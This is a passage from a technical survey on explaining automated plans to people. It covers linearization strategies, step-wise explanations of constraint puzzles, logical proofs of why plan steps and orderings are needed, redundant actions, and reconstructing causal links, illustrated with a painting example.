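A planner that uses decomposition can also merge all the steps under an abstract task into one step. The merged step should contain the kind of information recorded by PRIAR, a plan-reuse system that Polyak and Tate describe. For each part of a finished plan, PRIAR lists the facts that the part supplies to other parts, the facts it takes from them and the facts that must stay true throughout. It computes these lists for the individual actions and copies them up the hierarchy. A task such as "prepare the room" might contain twenty actions, but a reader who wants only an overview just needs to know what the task requires from the rest of the plan and what it provides. The program can show the twenty actions if the reader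 asks.

### Three orders for the painting plan

The same material can appear in the order in which the planner worked:

1. Add PaintCeiling for the first goal and PaintLadder for the second.
2. Rely on the ladder being dry at the start, and put PaintLadder after PaintCeiling to keep it dry for long enough.
3. Try OpenOldTin as a source of paint, and give up because the tin is not in the shed.
4. Add GetPaint for the ceiling, and use the same paint for the ladder.

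This order suits somebody debugging the planner, who may want to know why it considered the old tin at all. Of the three orders, only this one has a natural place for the dead branch.

Working backwards from the goals gives a different account:

1. The goals are a painted ceiling and a painted ladder, so the plan contains PaintCeiling and PaintLadder.
2. Both jobs need paint, so the plan contains GetPaint.
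3. PaintCeiling needs a dry ladder and PaintLadder wets it, so PaintCeiling comes first.

This order suits someone who has to approve the plan, because every reason refers to something already mentioned and they can stop reading when the detail no longer interests them. The program should introduce all the goals before explaining what any one of them needs. If it explained everything the ceiling goal needs first, it would have to mention the danger from PaintLadder before explaining why anyone was painting the ladder.

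The person doing the work will probably prefer the order of execution:

1. Get the paint, which is for both the ceiling and the ladder.
2. Paint the ceiling while the ladder is still dry.
3. Paint the ladder last, because this makes it wet.

This order can be hard to follow because an action's purpose usually lies in the future. The reader has to accept that the paint is for two jobs that come later. That is easy with three actions and known goals, but "fetch the small wrench, because step 31 needs it" explains little to someone who hasn't seen step 31. In a longer plan, it would help to begin with the goals and then relate each action to a goal or larger task that the reader already knows.

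### When the plan allows several orders

The painting plan has only one valid order, but a plan-space planner often allows several. Somebody then has to choose a linearization, a complete order that respects all the constraints. For example, a robot might have to connect two cables by plugging the two ends of each into different devices. If the four actions can happen in any order, there are 24 linearizations, and only eight of them finish one cable before starting the other. The robot could use any of the 24, but a person might find most of them odd.

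Bercher, Höller and colleagues, in *User-Centered Planning*, a 2017 book chapter from Ulm University, describe three strategies for choosing a linearization, which members of the group had first proposed in 2014. Their example is a program that helps people set up a home theater:

- Parameter similarity keeps actions together if they involve the same objects, such as the same device.
- The causal link strategy keeps an action close to the actions that use its effects, so that the user can remember what each one was for.
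- The decomposition strategy keeps actions together if they come from the same abstract task, on the assumption that whoever wrote the task model grouped them for a reason.

A program can use these strategies to pick actions one at a time or to find the best order for the whole plan. All of them depend on how the model is written. For example, PaintCeiling and PaintLadder have no parameters, so the first strategy would have no basis for ordering a larger plan made of such actions. The causal link strategy also depends on which links the planner happened to choose.

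The choice of linearization also affects the explanation. Bercher and colleagues distinguish orderings that the plan requires from those introduced only by the linearization. If a user asks why one action comes before another and the plan doesn't require that order, the program can reply that it chose the order to be easy to follow and that the user may change it. To do this, it must keep the two kinds of ordering separate. A program that linearized the plan first and then looked for reasons might invent a technical justification for an order chosen only to be easy to follow.

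When Leichtmann, Bercher and colleagues (2018) reported an exploratory study in *Towards a Companion System Incorporating Human Planning Behavior*, nobody had tested whether people find these orders natural. The researchers asked 39 students to connect a virtual home theater by moving cables and devices on a screen, recorded each action, and calculated how likely one action was to follow another. For most cables, students who had just used a cable were more likely to use it again than to switch to another, but they showed no such tendency with devices.

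Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that parameter similarity is promising. Their result also corrects the 2017 chapter, which had suggested that it was reasonable to finish one device before starting the next. A program that did this would be right to group actions by a shared parameter, but device would be the wrong parameter to use. The evidence doesn't clearly favor parameter similarity over decomposition, though, because grouping actions by a task such as "connect the player to the receiver" would also put the two ends of a cable together.

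A more basic reason for caution is that the students were solving the problem themselves, not following a plan or judging an explanation. Most were also beginners, and they solved between 38 and 67 percent of the cases, depending on the scenario. Beginners may not want to receive instructions in the order in which they try things, and that order can change with very little teaching. When the researchers told 23 of the students to follow the signal from its source, 74 percent of this group's first actions in the first scenario involved a source device, compared with 44 percent for the other group.

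### Step-wise explanations of constraint problems

Researchers in constraint solving have studied the order of steps in an explanation more closely than planning researchers have. A constraint problem consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules the values must satisfy. Sudoku and drawing up a hospital rota are examples. A solver finds values that satisfy all the rules or shows that none exist.

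Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, apply the idea to logic grid puzzles. In one, the reader has to work out which diner ate which pasta with which sauce, and at what price. Besides the printed clues, such puzzles have implicit rules, such as that each person chose exactly one sauce. An explanation step consists of some facts already established (*E*), some clues or rules (*S*), and the new facts that follow from them (*N*). To explain a new fact, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a minimal conflict, a set of facts, clues and rules that cannot all hold but could if any one were dropped. The rest of the conflict, without the assumption, explains the new fact and contains nothing unnecessary.

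There are usually many possible steps, so Bogaerts and colleagues give each one a cost:

cost = base(*S*) + |*E*| + 5·|*S*|

Here |*E*| is the number of facts and |*S*| the number of clues and rules. The base is 0 for a single implicit rule, 100 for several implicit rules together, and otherwise 100 for each clue. Suppose the reader knows that the arrabiata sauce went with the farfalle, and concludes that it did not go with any other pasta. This step uses one fact and one implicit rule, so its total is 6. A step that draws something new from one clue alone has a total of 105. The program builds the sequence greedily, always adding the available step with the lowest total. It therefore draws every conclusion it can from single implicit rules before using another clue, as many people do when they solve these puzzles.

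Bogaerts and colleagues chose the numbers by observing what seemed hard in such puzzles, and they acknowledge that measures like this are often subjective. The smallest step is not always the easiest. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) compares two explanations for the same Sudoku cell. The first uses eight facts and one rule, and the second uses four facts and three rules. The second is smaller, with seven items rather than nine, but Foschini and colleagues consider the first easier to understand. Counting each rule as five facts produces the ranking they want, with 13 for the first and 19 for the second, even without a base cost.

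Foschini and colleagues propose learning the weights from each user instead of fixing them in advance. The program shows the user two explanations and asks which is better. It then adjusts the weight of each feature in proportion to how much more of it the rejected explanation had. In the Sudoku example, suppose facts and rules both start with a weight of 1, the learning rate is 0.2, and the user prefers the explanation with eight facts. The weight for facts drops to 0.2 and the weight for rules rises to 1.4. The preferred explanation now costs 3 and the other costs 5. (The real method also rescales the features, since some have much larger values than others.)

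The program learns nothing from the user's choice if one explanation in the pair is worse in every respect. Foschini and colleagues therefore require the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one feature, and they vary features that seem important or that earlier questions covered little. This produced better explanations than the standard way of choosing pairs, both with simulated users and with people solving Sudokus.

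Some steps are hard to follow even when they are as small as possible. In the pasta puzzle, one clue is that whoever ordered rotini paid $8 more or $8 less than Damon. Together with three known facts, this clue implies that farfalle does not cost $8, but few readers would see this immediately. Bogaerts and colleagues let the reader expand such a step into a nested explanation, which assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. If farfalle did cost $8, Damon, who did not eat it, would not have paid $8. Farfalle would also not cost $16, so rotini would be the only dish left that could. The clue would then require Damon to have paid $8, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that he did not.

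Each step of a nested explanation must be simpler than the step it explains, or the extra detail would not help. In ten puzzles, the program found a nested explanation for every step that combined a clue with implicit rules. These explanations averaged between two and four steps. A planning explainer could use the same approach for an ordering that depends on several threats, by assuming the opposite order and showing what goes wrong.

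### Steps from the solver's own log

Finding the simplest step each time is slow. Bogaerts and colleagues' program took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain a single puzzle. The program also works best when every new fact is part of the answer, as in a puzzle. If the problem has no solution, the program could keep deriving true facts that are unrelated to the reason.

Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, address this by computing a sequence and then removing whatever it can do without. They call a step "loose" if the rest of the sequence still works without it. They call a step "atomic" if no series of steps, each using fewer of its constraints, could replace it. Their example has these four constraints, where *x* and *y* can be 1 to 3 and the other variables can be 0 to 3:

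- *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 7
- *x* + *y* + *w* ≤ 4
- *x* ≤ *v*
- *v* + *z* ≤ 3

One explanation of why the constraints have no solution shows that *z* cannot be 0, then combines the first two constraints to show that *z* must be 3, and finally combines the last two to reach a contradiction. The first step is loose, because the second doesn't need it. The last step is not atomic, because it can be split into two easier steps. The first of these shows that *v* must be at least 1, because *x* is, and the second that *v* + *z* would then be at least 4. Dropping the loose step and splitting the last one gives a better sequence, which also has three steps, but none is loose and only one uses more than one constraint.

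An explanation of a plan can't omit unnecessary steps as freely as an explanation of a proof can. A reader never misses an unnecessary step in a proof, but if a plan includes a pointless second trip for paint, that trip remains in the plan even after the program deletes its explanation.

Solvers can also keep a log of their reasoning so that another program can check it. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for turning such a log into a step-wise explanation. A solver's log is much harder to read than a log of flaws and repairs, because the solver may have rewritten the user's constraints and added variables of its own. The method removes steps about those extra variables and restores the user's original constraints. It then works backwards from the conclusion, keeping only the steps that later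 ones depend on. It also removes intermediate results that involve several variables at once, and merges steps that have the same reasons. When it removes a step that a later one relies on, it adds the removed step's reasons to the later step. This keeps the sequence valid but makes some of the remaining steps larger.

The program can also minimize the reasons for each step, looking for a smaller set among all the user's constraints and earlier results. Bleukx and colleagues compared both versions with the method from 2023, which computes the sequence without a log. They used unsolvable Sudokus, job-shop scheduling problems with too little time, and constraint models into which they had put mistakes. The table gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the average number of constraints in the largest step:

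| Method | Sudoku | Job-shop scheduling | Models with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the log, without minimizing | 85.9 (7.5) | 24.3 (2.7) | 11.5 (3.5) |
| From the log, with minimizing | 62.6 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.0) | 8.6 (2.0) |
| Computed afterwards | 37.2 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.4) |

The simplest log method was about 100 times faster than computing the sequence afterwards on the Sudoku and scheduling problems, and even the slowest was at least ten times faster. The older method also ran out of time or memory on 29 of the 102 models with mistakes, which the table leaves out. For scheduling, minimizing makes the log sequences almost as good as those computed afterwards. For Sudoku, they remain considerably worse because the log contains only the intermediate facts that the solver happened to derive, and cleaning it up cannot add the easier ones that the solver missed. Quality here was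 measured by size, and the experiment did not test whether people understood the shorter sequences better.

### How a sequence can still go wrong

A correct sequence may have too many steps. Bogaerts and colleagues' explanations took 110 to 122 steps for nine puzzles from a booklet, and 83 for the pasta puzzle. Most of these steps were trivial, such as filling in the rest of a row. In the first booklet puzzle, only 21 of the 112 steps involved a clue. An explanation that showed those 21 and let the reader expand the rest would be much easier to follow, but the program's measure does not penalize length because it scores steps individually. An explanation of a plan could similarly group routine actions and show separately any action whose position depends on a threat.

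Pruning and merging can also leave a step that depends on something the reader hasn't seen. A program can catch this by checking that each step in the finished sequence relies only on the initial state, the goals or earlier steps. If the explanation follows the order of execution, a step's purpose comes after it, so the program should instead check that the explanation has at least named the later action or goal that the step serves.

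Accidents of the search are harder to spot because the explanation may still read well. The planner happened to work on the ceiling's need for paint first, so the painting log records GetPaint as an action for the ceiling that the ladder then shared. An explanation based on this record could easily say that the painter buys paint for the ceiling and uses what is left on the ladder. Merging the two entries removes the false suggestion that the ceiling matters more.

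Merging can't help if the search affected which reasons are in the log. In *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026) built explanations from the logs of problems that require a lot of search. The explanations were often concise, but some had deeply nested steps, and the results depended on how the solver had generated its proof. One way to check a plan-space planner for this would be to run it again with a different rule for choosing flaws. In the painting problem, dealing with the paint before the ladder would change the order of the log but lead to the same four merged steps. If a different rule changed the merged steps, the explanation would partly reflect how the planner had searched.

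## Proving why a step or an ordering belongs in the plan

Pruning and merging can make an explanation easier to read, but they don't ensure that every remaining reason is correct. Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, ensure this by treating an explanation as a proof. Their program translates the finished plan and parts of the planner's log into first-order logic, adds general rules about what counts as a reason, and then proves that a particular action belongs in the plan or that one action must come before another. They argue that users can rely on every explanation, provided that the planner returns only valid plans.

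### Facts and rules

Seegebarth and colleagues use a hybrid planner, which combines plan-space planning with decomposition. A purely hierarchical planner starts from tasks to carry out rather than facts to achieve, as Georgievski and Aiello explain in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014). A hybrid planner accepts both tasks and goals. Its abstract tasks have preconditions and effects, as actions do, so it can also add a task just to supply a missing fact.

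The formulas treat actions and abstract tasks alike, as "plan steps", and describe the plan with two kinds of statement:

- CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) is a causal relation. It means that plan step *s* makes *p* true for plan step *s*′. The program writes one for each causal link, such as CR(GetPaint, has-paint, PaintCeiling).
- DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) is a decomposition relation. It means that the planner added *s* when it replaced the abstract task *s*′ using the method *m*.

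The finished plan contains the causal links but not the abstract tasks, because the planner has replaced them all. The decomposition relations therefore have to come from the log. To keep the notation uniform, the program treats everything in the initial plan as the result of decomposing an imaginary task, top, with a method called m_top.

Four rules then determine when a plan step *s* is necessary, written Nec(*s*), although "necessary" is too strong a word. Each rule applies to every *s*, and Finish stands for the goals.

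| Reason for *s* | Rule |
|---|---|
| It supports a goal | ∃*g* CR(*s*, *g*, Finish) ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| It supports a necessary plan step | ∃*s*′, *p* [CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| It belongs to the initial plan | DR(*s*, m_top, top) ⇒ Nec(*s*) |
| It comes from decomposing a necessary task | ∃*s*′, *m* [DR(*s*, *m*, *s*′) ∧ Nec(*s*′)] ⇒ Nec(*s*) |

In the painting plan, PaintCeiling is necessary because it supplies ceiling-painted to Finish. GetPaint is also necessary because it supplies has-paint to PaintCeiling. The second rule must include Nec(*s*′) because supplying a fact to an unnecessary action does not make a step necessary. OpenOldTin does not appear because the formulas describe only the finished plan and how the planner arrived at it.

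### Why open the photo album?

The main example is a plan for emailing a picture from a phone. One abstract task, displayPic, breaks down into opening the photo album (enterAlbum) and selecting a picture (selectPic). Another, sendPic, breaks down into pressing "send by email" (pressSendByEMail), choosing a recipient and pressing "send". Here is the proof that enterAlbum is necessary:

| Conclusion | Statement it uses | Reason |
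|---|---|---|
| Nec(sendPic) | DR(sendPic, m_top, top) | belongs to the initial plan |
| Nec(pressSendByEMail) | DR(pressSendByEMail, sendPicByEMail, sendPic) | comes from decomposing sendPic |
| Nec(selectPic) | CR(selectPic, PicSelected, pressSendByEMail) | supports pressSendByEMail |
| Nec(enterAlbum) | CR(enterAlbum, InAlbumMode, selectPic) | supports selectPic |

The proof is close to an ordinary explanation when read from the bottom up. The user opens the album to select a picture, and selects one so that they can press "send by email". Pressing that button is part of sending the picture, which is one of the tasks the planner was given.

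Finding a proof like this is easy. Every step is in the plan because it was in the initial plan, supplies a fact or came from a decomposition, so the program can follow any chain of reasons without reaching a dead end. Bercher and colleagues point out that the search cannot run forever without an answer, as proof search in first-order logic can in general, because the rules are Horn formulas, which a standard technique from logic programming can handle. A Horn formula derives a single conclusion from a list of conditions.

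### Giving reasons at the level of tasks

In a plan with hundreds of actions, a proof that uses causal links between individual actions may need dozens of those links. Abstract tasks could shorten the proof, but the finished plan has no causal links to or from abstract tasks. Without those links, the rules also fail to cover some actions. If the planner added displayPic only because something had to select a picture, then displayPic was not in the initial plan and did not come from decomposing another task, so none of the four rules applies to it.

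Seegebarth and colleagues fill the gap with two more rules, which lift causal relations from the parts of a task to the task itself:

- DR(*s*″, *m*, *s*′) ∧ CR(*s*, *p*, *s*″) ⇒ CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′). If *s* supplies a fact to part of a task, it supplies that fact to the task.
- DR(*s*″, *m*, *s*) ∧ CR(*s*″, *p*, *s*′) ⇒ CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′). If part of a task supplies a fact, the task supplies it.

For example, selectPic supplies PicSelected to pressSendByEMail. Since selectPic is part of displayPic, displayPic also supplies it to pressSendByEMail. Since pressSendByEMail is part of sendPic, displayPic supplies PicSelected to sendPic as well. The program can now prove, without mentioning any buttons, that enterAlbum is necessary because it is part of displaying the picture, which the user has to do before sending it.

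A task should not inherit a precondition that it satisfies internally. Pressing "send" requires a recipient, but choosing one is also part of sendPic, so Seegebarth and colleagues do not count having a recipient as a precondition of sendPic. The rules as printed do not enforce this. They imply that choosing a recipient supplies a fact to sendPic, the task it belongs to, and that sendPic supplies the same fact to itself. These conclusions cannot justify a plan step that has no other reason to be there, but they add proofs with circular steps to the list of possible proofs, so an implementation should block them.

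The facts can also be too detailed. One could explain sendPic by the goals of having the picture attached to an email and having the email sent. This is true, but the user presumably just wants the other person to have the picture. The task model can therefore define an abstract fact, PicTransferred, as any of three combinations: the picture is attached and the email sent, the picture is printed and the fax sent, or the picture is attached and the multimedia message sent. Further rules replace the two detailed goals with PicTransferred. The reason for sendPic is then that the goal is to transfer the picture. Seegebarth and colleagues admit that this explanation is plausible but trivial.

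### Proving that the order matters

If one action supplies a fact to another, it has to come first. Abstract tasks complicate this because they last for a while. The formulas therefore give each plan step a start, *s*⁻, and an end, *s*⁺, which coincide if the step is an action. What follows from CR(*s*, *p*, *s*′) depends on which of the two are tasks:

| Supplier *s* | User *s*′ | What follows |
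|---|---|---|
| action | action | *s*⁺ < *s*′⁻ |
| action | task | *s*⁺ < *s*′⁺ |
| task | action | *s*⁻ < *s*′⁻ |
| task | task | *s*⁻ < *s*′⁺ |

The conclusions about tasks are weaker because a task can begin before the step that supplies it with a fact. In another version of the phone plan, the user opens the album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes a picture and then selects it. Taking the picture supplies a fact to the task of displaying it, but that task began when the user opened the album. The program can conclude only that the user takes the picture before the task ends. If something comes before every part of a task, the program can draw the stronger conclusion that it comes before the whole task. In this plan, opening the album comes before the whole task of obtaining a picture.

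The program combines two of these results to prove that enterAlbum ends before sendPic does. The causal link between enterAlbum and selectPic puts enterAlbum first, and the lifted relation between selectPic and sendPic puts selectPic before the end of sendPic. A method can also impose an order on the tasks it introduces. Bercher and colleagues count such an order as necessary if the task the method carries out is necessary.

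None of this explains why PaintCeiling comes before PaintLadder. PaintCeiling supplies nothing to PaintLadder, and no method puts them in order. The real reason is a threat, but causal relations record only what plan steps make true for each other. The program therefore needs the threats from the log. When the planner has removed a threat by placing an action after the user of a causal link, the program adds a statement such as Pro(PaintLadder, PaintCeiling), short for "promotion". If the planner placed the action before the supplier instead, the program uses Dem, for "demotion". For two actions, the rule is:

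Dem(*s*, *s*′) ∨ Pro(*s*′, *s*) ⇒ *s*⁺ < *s*′⁻

Entry 4 of the painting log provides the Pro statement, which the rule uses to prove that PaintCeiling comes first. Without that entry, the plan would still contain the ordering, but the program could not justify it. The proof does not mention the dry ladder, because Pro includes only the two actions. A useful answer also needs the threatened fact, which the log records in its flaws column.

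### Choosing among thousands of proofs

Seegebarth and colleagues tested a prototype on a plan from a larger version of the phone example, which had over 130 kinds of task. The plan had 26 actions, and the planner had decomposed 21 abstract tasks to produce it, which made 47 plan steps to explain. The program had two seconds per step on an ordinary desktop computer to find as many different explanations as possible. It found between 1 and 8,147 per step, with an average of 961. For 37 of the steps, it found every explanation before the time ran out.

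The average gives a poor idea of the typical case, since the median was 58 and six plan steps had only one explanation. It is also too low, because the program reached the time limit on the other ten plan steps, including the one with 8,147 explanations. The number of explanations grows quickly because many plan steps supply several facts, each of which can start a different route to a goal. Ten successive choices between two routes produce 1,024 proofs.

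Any of these proofs would be correct, so the program needs another way to choose between them. The shortest proof can be uninformative. For instance, pressSendByEMail is necessary because it is part of sendPic, which was in the initial plan, but that does not help someone who wants to know what pressing the button achieves. A longer proof contains more information but may overwhelm the reader.

Seegebarth and colleagues suggest several other criteria but don't test them. The program could avoid tasks that the user has never seen, or prefer steps that are critical to the plan. It could tell an experienced phone user to "obtain a picture" without explaining how to open the camera. It could also leave out steps that the user can fill in, but the proof would then be incomplete.

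Choosing the level of detail is harder when the user's level of knowledge is unknown. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, address this case by representing the user's understanding as a simplified version of the planner's task model. Their algorithms search the possible simplified versions for a minimal explanation.

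A single proof can be sufficient to justify an action and still hide other reasons for it that the user needs to know. GetPaint has two proofs in the painting plan, one through the ceiling and one through the ladder. A user who sees only the first might reasonably conclude that they can skip getting paint if they decide not to paint the ceiling. Before choosing a proof, the program should at least collect the action's direct uses, as the merged explanation step for GetPaint does.

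### An action with a proof may still be unnecessary

Seegebarth and colleagues define a necessary plan step as one whose removal would make the plan unexecutable. They add that a different plan might not need it. But the four rules do not establish even this limited kind of necessity.

Suppose the goals are *p* and *q*. Action A makes *p* true, action B makes both *p* and *q* true, and neither has any preconditions. A planner that works on *p* first may add A and link it to *p*. It then has to add B for *q*. Since the plan contains CR(A, *p*, Finish), the first rule proves that A is necessary. But B achieves both goals alone, so the plan would still work without A.

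A second trip for paint, which pruning would not remove from the painting plan, would have a proof for the same reason.

The claim holds in a narrower sense. Deleting A makes *p* an open condition, so the plan is no longer finished, but the planner can repair it immediately by linking B to *p*. The proof does establish that the plan uses A for something, and that this use leads, directly or through other plan steps, to a goal or a task in the initial plan. Bercher and colleagues, from the same research group, adopted this more modest interpretation in 2017. They still use the word "necessity", but say they are explaining the purpose of an action within the plan.

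The distinction was already familiar in planning research. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, define several levels of justification, including these:

- An action is backward justified if it is the last to make true some fact that a goal or another backward-justified action needs. If someone pours hot water into a cup and then puts the cup in a microwave, the microwave is backward justified because it was the last thing to make the water hot, even though the water was hot already.
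- An action is well-justified if the plan fails without it. Someone who boils water, pours it into a cup and then microwaves the cup could skip either the boiling or the microwaving, so neither is well-justified.
- A plan is perfectly justified if it contains no group of actions that one could remove together. Filling a cup, emptying it, filling it again and microwaving it fails this test. Leaving out only the emptying or only the second filling would break the plan, but leaving out both would not.

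A proof from recorded causal links can be weaker than any of these. If A comes before B, A is not even backward justified, because B is the last action to make *p* true. A still has a proof, because the planner happened to link it to *p*.

Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, consider explanations of this sort "of doubtful use" when the action is redundant. They recommend removing redundant actions first, so that nobody has to ask about them. In a simple sequence of actions, testing one action is easy: it can be left out to see whether the remaining plan still works. Deciding whether any group of actions can be removed is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is always fast.

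Olz and Bercher prove that testing whether a plan can work without even one given action is NP-complete if the plan is only partially ordered and the program may add causal links and orderings after removing the action. In their example, one action supplies two facts that later actions need. Without it, the plan fails in some of the orders it allows, but the program can repair the plan by choosing new suppliers and putting two of the remaining actions in a particular order. The test is hard because the program may have to try every order of the later actions that could take over as suppliers. If there are no such actions, the test is fast.

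Plans can contain many redundant actions when the planner aims for speed. Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, report extreme cases in which 50 or 55 percent of the actions were redundant, depending on the planner and the type of problem. They remove such actions by creating a new planning problem in which the planner either carries out or skips each action of the original plan in turn. The lowest-cost solution gives the lowest-cost version of the plan without redundant actions, provided that zero-cost actions are handled carefully. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, extend the idea to plans that no longer fit within a cost limit, where some goals must also be dropped.

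An optimal plan needs none of this cleaning up, because every action in it is justified, according to *ACPBench* (2024), a set of test questions about planning. This assumes that every action has a positive cost, since a useless zero-cost action does not raise the plan's total cost.

In a plan built by decomposition, an action may be present only because a method includes it. If the album were already open, enterAlbum would contribute nothing, but the method for displaying a picture would still include it. Deleting it would leave a plan that works but no longer follows the method. The causal proof would therefore be misleading, and it would be better to explain that enterAlbum is part of the prescribed way to display a picture.

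### Recent work on hierarchical plans

Orderings can be unnecessary too. In *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy*, Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in hierarchical plans. They started with plans whose actions formed a single sequence and used two methods to remove unnecessary orderings. The simpler method keeps an ordering if a decomposition method imposes it or if the two actions interfere. Actions interfere if the earlier one makes true a fact that the later one needs, or if the later one makes false a fact that the earlier one needs or makes true. The other method searches for the smallest set of orderings that keeps the plan valid, without reversing any of the original ones.

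Over 71 problems, both methods reduced the average number of orderings from about 134 to 121, so roughly a tenth of the orderings were there only because the planner had produced a sequence. This share varied a lot between types of problem. Every ordering was necessary in one type, but more than a quarter were unnecessary in another, which involved satellites.

On four problems about planetary rovers, the simpler method reduced the average number of orderings from 39 to 32, and the other reduced it to 28.5. Some pairs of actions therefore interfered but did not need a fixed order, for example because another action could supply the same fact. A proof based on a causal link has the same limitation as the proof for A. It shows that the order is necessary given the action the planner chose to supply the fact, but choosing another action might have made a different order possible.

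Few researchers seem to have built directly on the 2012 proofs. The call for papers for a hierarchical planning workshop at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, still listed explanation as a topic of interest (ICAPS, 2025). The proofs cannot show why the planner chose a particular method. For example, the relation DR(pressSendByEMail, sendPicByEMail, sendPic) records that the planner chose email, but not why it chose email over fax.

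*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) addresses a similar question for programs that are designed around beliefs, desires and intentions and choose from plans a programmer has written in advance. A goal-plan tree represents the choices, with actions at the ends of its branches and a condition attached to each option for achieving a goal. In one type of choice, the agent takes an option only if its condition is true and the conditions of all earlier options are false. If email came before fax in the list of options, an agent that sent a fax could explain that it had not used email because the condition for email was false.

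A hybrid planner may have no such condition to use in an explanation. It might have chosen email because the fax method led to a dead end in the search, or because email had a better heuristic score. To explain the choice, it would need the full log entry for the unrefined task, not just the decomposition relation.

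## Explaining a plan when no record was kept

A forward-search planner doesn't log flaws and repairs, so a program that explains its plans has to work out the reasons afterwards. The finished sequence of actions and the task model are enough to rebuild the causal links, and therefore any proof that uses only those links, but they are not always enough for a sensible explanation.

### Working backwards from the goals

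In January 2020, a robotics institute at the German Aerospace Center held an internal competition called the Green Button Challenge. The task was to give a robot a green button. On the first press, the robot would state what it was doing, and on the second it would explain why. Stulp, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability and Knowledge Representation in Robotics*, describe the winner, a humanoid space assistant called Rollin' Justin. Justin's plans came from Fast Downward, a forward-search planner, so its programmers rebuilt the causal links with a procedure like this:

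```
for each step of the plan, from Finish back to the first action:
    for each fact that the step needs:
        look through the earlier actions, latest first
        if one of them makes the fact true:
            link that action to the step, and stop looking
        otherwise:
            the fact was already true at the start
```

Finish needs the goals, as before. For the painting plan GetPaint, PaintCeiling, PaintLadder, the procedure runs as follows:

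| Step | Fact it needs | Actions checked | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | ceiling-painted | PaintLadder, PaintCeiling | PaintCeiling |
| Finish | ladder-painted | PaintLadder | PaintLadder |
| PaintLadder | has-paint | PaintCeiling, GetPaint | GetPaint |
| PaintCeiling | has-paint | GetPaint | GetPaint |
| PaintCeiling | ladder-dry | GetPaint | Start |

These are the same five causal links that the plan-space planner made. Choosing the latest producer is always safe in a valid sequence, because if some action after the producer had undone the fact, the fact would have been false when the plan required it.

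A partially ordered plan requires more care, because an action that undoes the fact may fall between the producer and the step that needs the fact in some orders but not in others. Kambhampati and Kedar (1991) ran into this problem when generalizing plans made for particular blocks. Their example puts block A on B and block C on D, in either order. A program that checked only one order might wrongly generalize the plan to any blocks, including A on B and B on C. That version works in only one order, because the robot can't pick up B once A is on it. Their procedure accepts a producer only if it has to come before the step that needs the fact and no action that could fall between the two undoes the fact. The running time grows with the cube of the number of actions, which is manageable for most plans.

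Justin answers a "why" question by following the links forward from the current action. While turning a solar panel, for example, it answers that it wants the panel aligned for cleaning, so that it can clean the panel, so that the panel will be clean. If the user presses the button again, it replies, "I don't know. Nobody told me."

When an action has several links, Justin follows the one for the first effect in the action's definition. Stulp and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the definition listed the main effect before the side effects. This rule does not help with GetPaint, whose two links carry the same fact. Stulp and colleagues also mention choosing the nearest or the furthest link. The nearest would lead to the ceiling and the furthest to the ladder, but either way the user would hear about only one of the two jobs.

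The chain does not always reach a goal, because planners sometimes include actions that contribute nothing. Stulp and colleagues argue that it always does, since such an action would not be in the plan. But if the plan has two trips for paint, the procedure links both jobs to the second trip and leaves the first with no links. Justin would be unable to give a reason for the first trip, which is accurate because that trip contributes nothing.

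Other redundant actions do get a link. In the earlier example, action A makes *p* true and action B makes both *p* and *q* true. If A comes after B, it is the latest producer of *p*, so the procedure links it to the goal even though the plan works without it. A fairly quick test would detect this redundancy. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) calls an action "greedily justified" if removing it and every later action that depends on it makes the plan fail. A is not greedily justified, so the program can delete it before rebuilding the links.

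### Validation structures

People treated sets of links as explanations of plans long before the green button. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) defines a validation as a four-part list, (*E*, *n*ₛ, *C*, *n*_d), meaning that effect *E* of action *n*ₛ satisfies condition *C* of action *n*_d. In the painting plan, one validation is (has-paint, GetPaint, has-paint, PaintCeiling). All the validations in a plan make up its validation structure, which shows how every precondition and goal comes to be true.

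They built it to change old plans, not to explain them to people. Planning from scratch is slow, and most planners of the time were no faster at a problem they had nearly solved before. STRIPS could store successful sequences of actions, but it could only replay a stored sequence or part of one, as it had no means of changing the steps in the middle. Kambhampati and Hendler's program PRIAR compares the old plan's validations with the new problem and looks for three kinds of defect:

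- A validation is missing if some condition has no support. This happens if the owner now wants the door painted too.
- A validation fails if its source no longer supplies the fact, or if another action could undo the fact before it is needed. If the ladder is wet at the start, the validation for ladder-dry fails.
- A validation is unnecessary if it no longer leads to a goal, as when the owner decides to leave the ceiling alone.

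In the last case, PRIAR deletes any action whose effects have no other use, then applies the same check to the actions that supplied the deleted action's preconditions. It would delete PaintCeiling and keep GetPaint. The dependencies in the painting log lead to the same answer, but PRIAR gets it from the structure of the plan.

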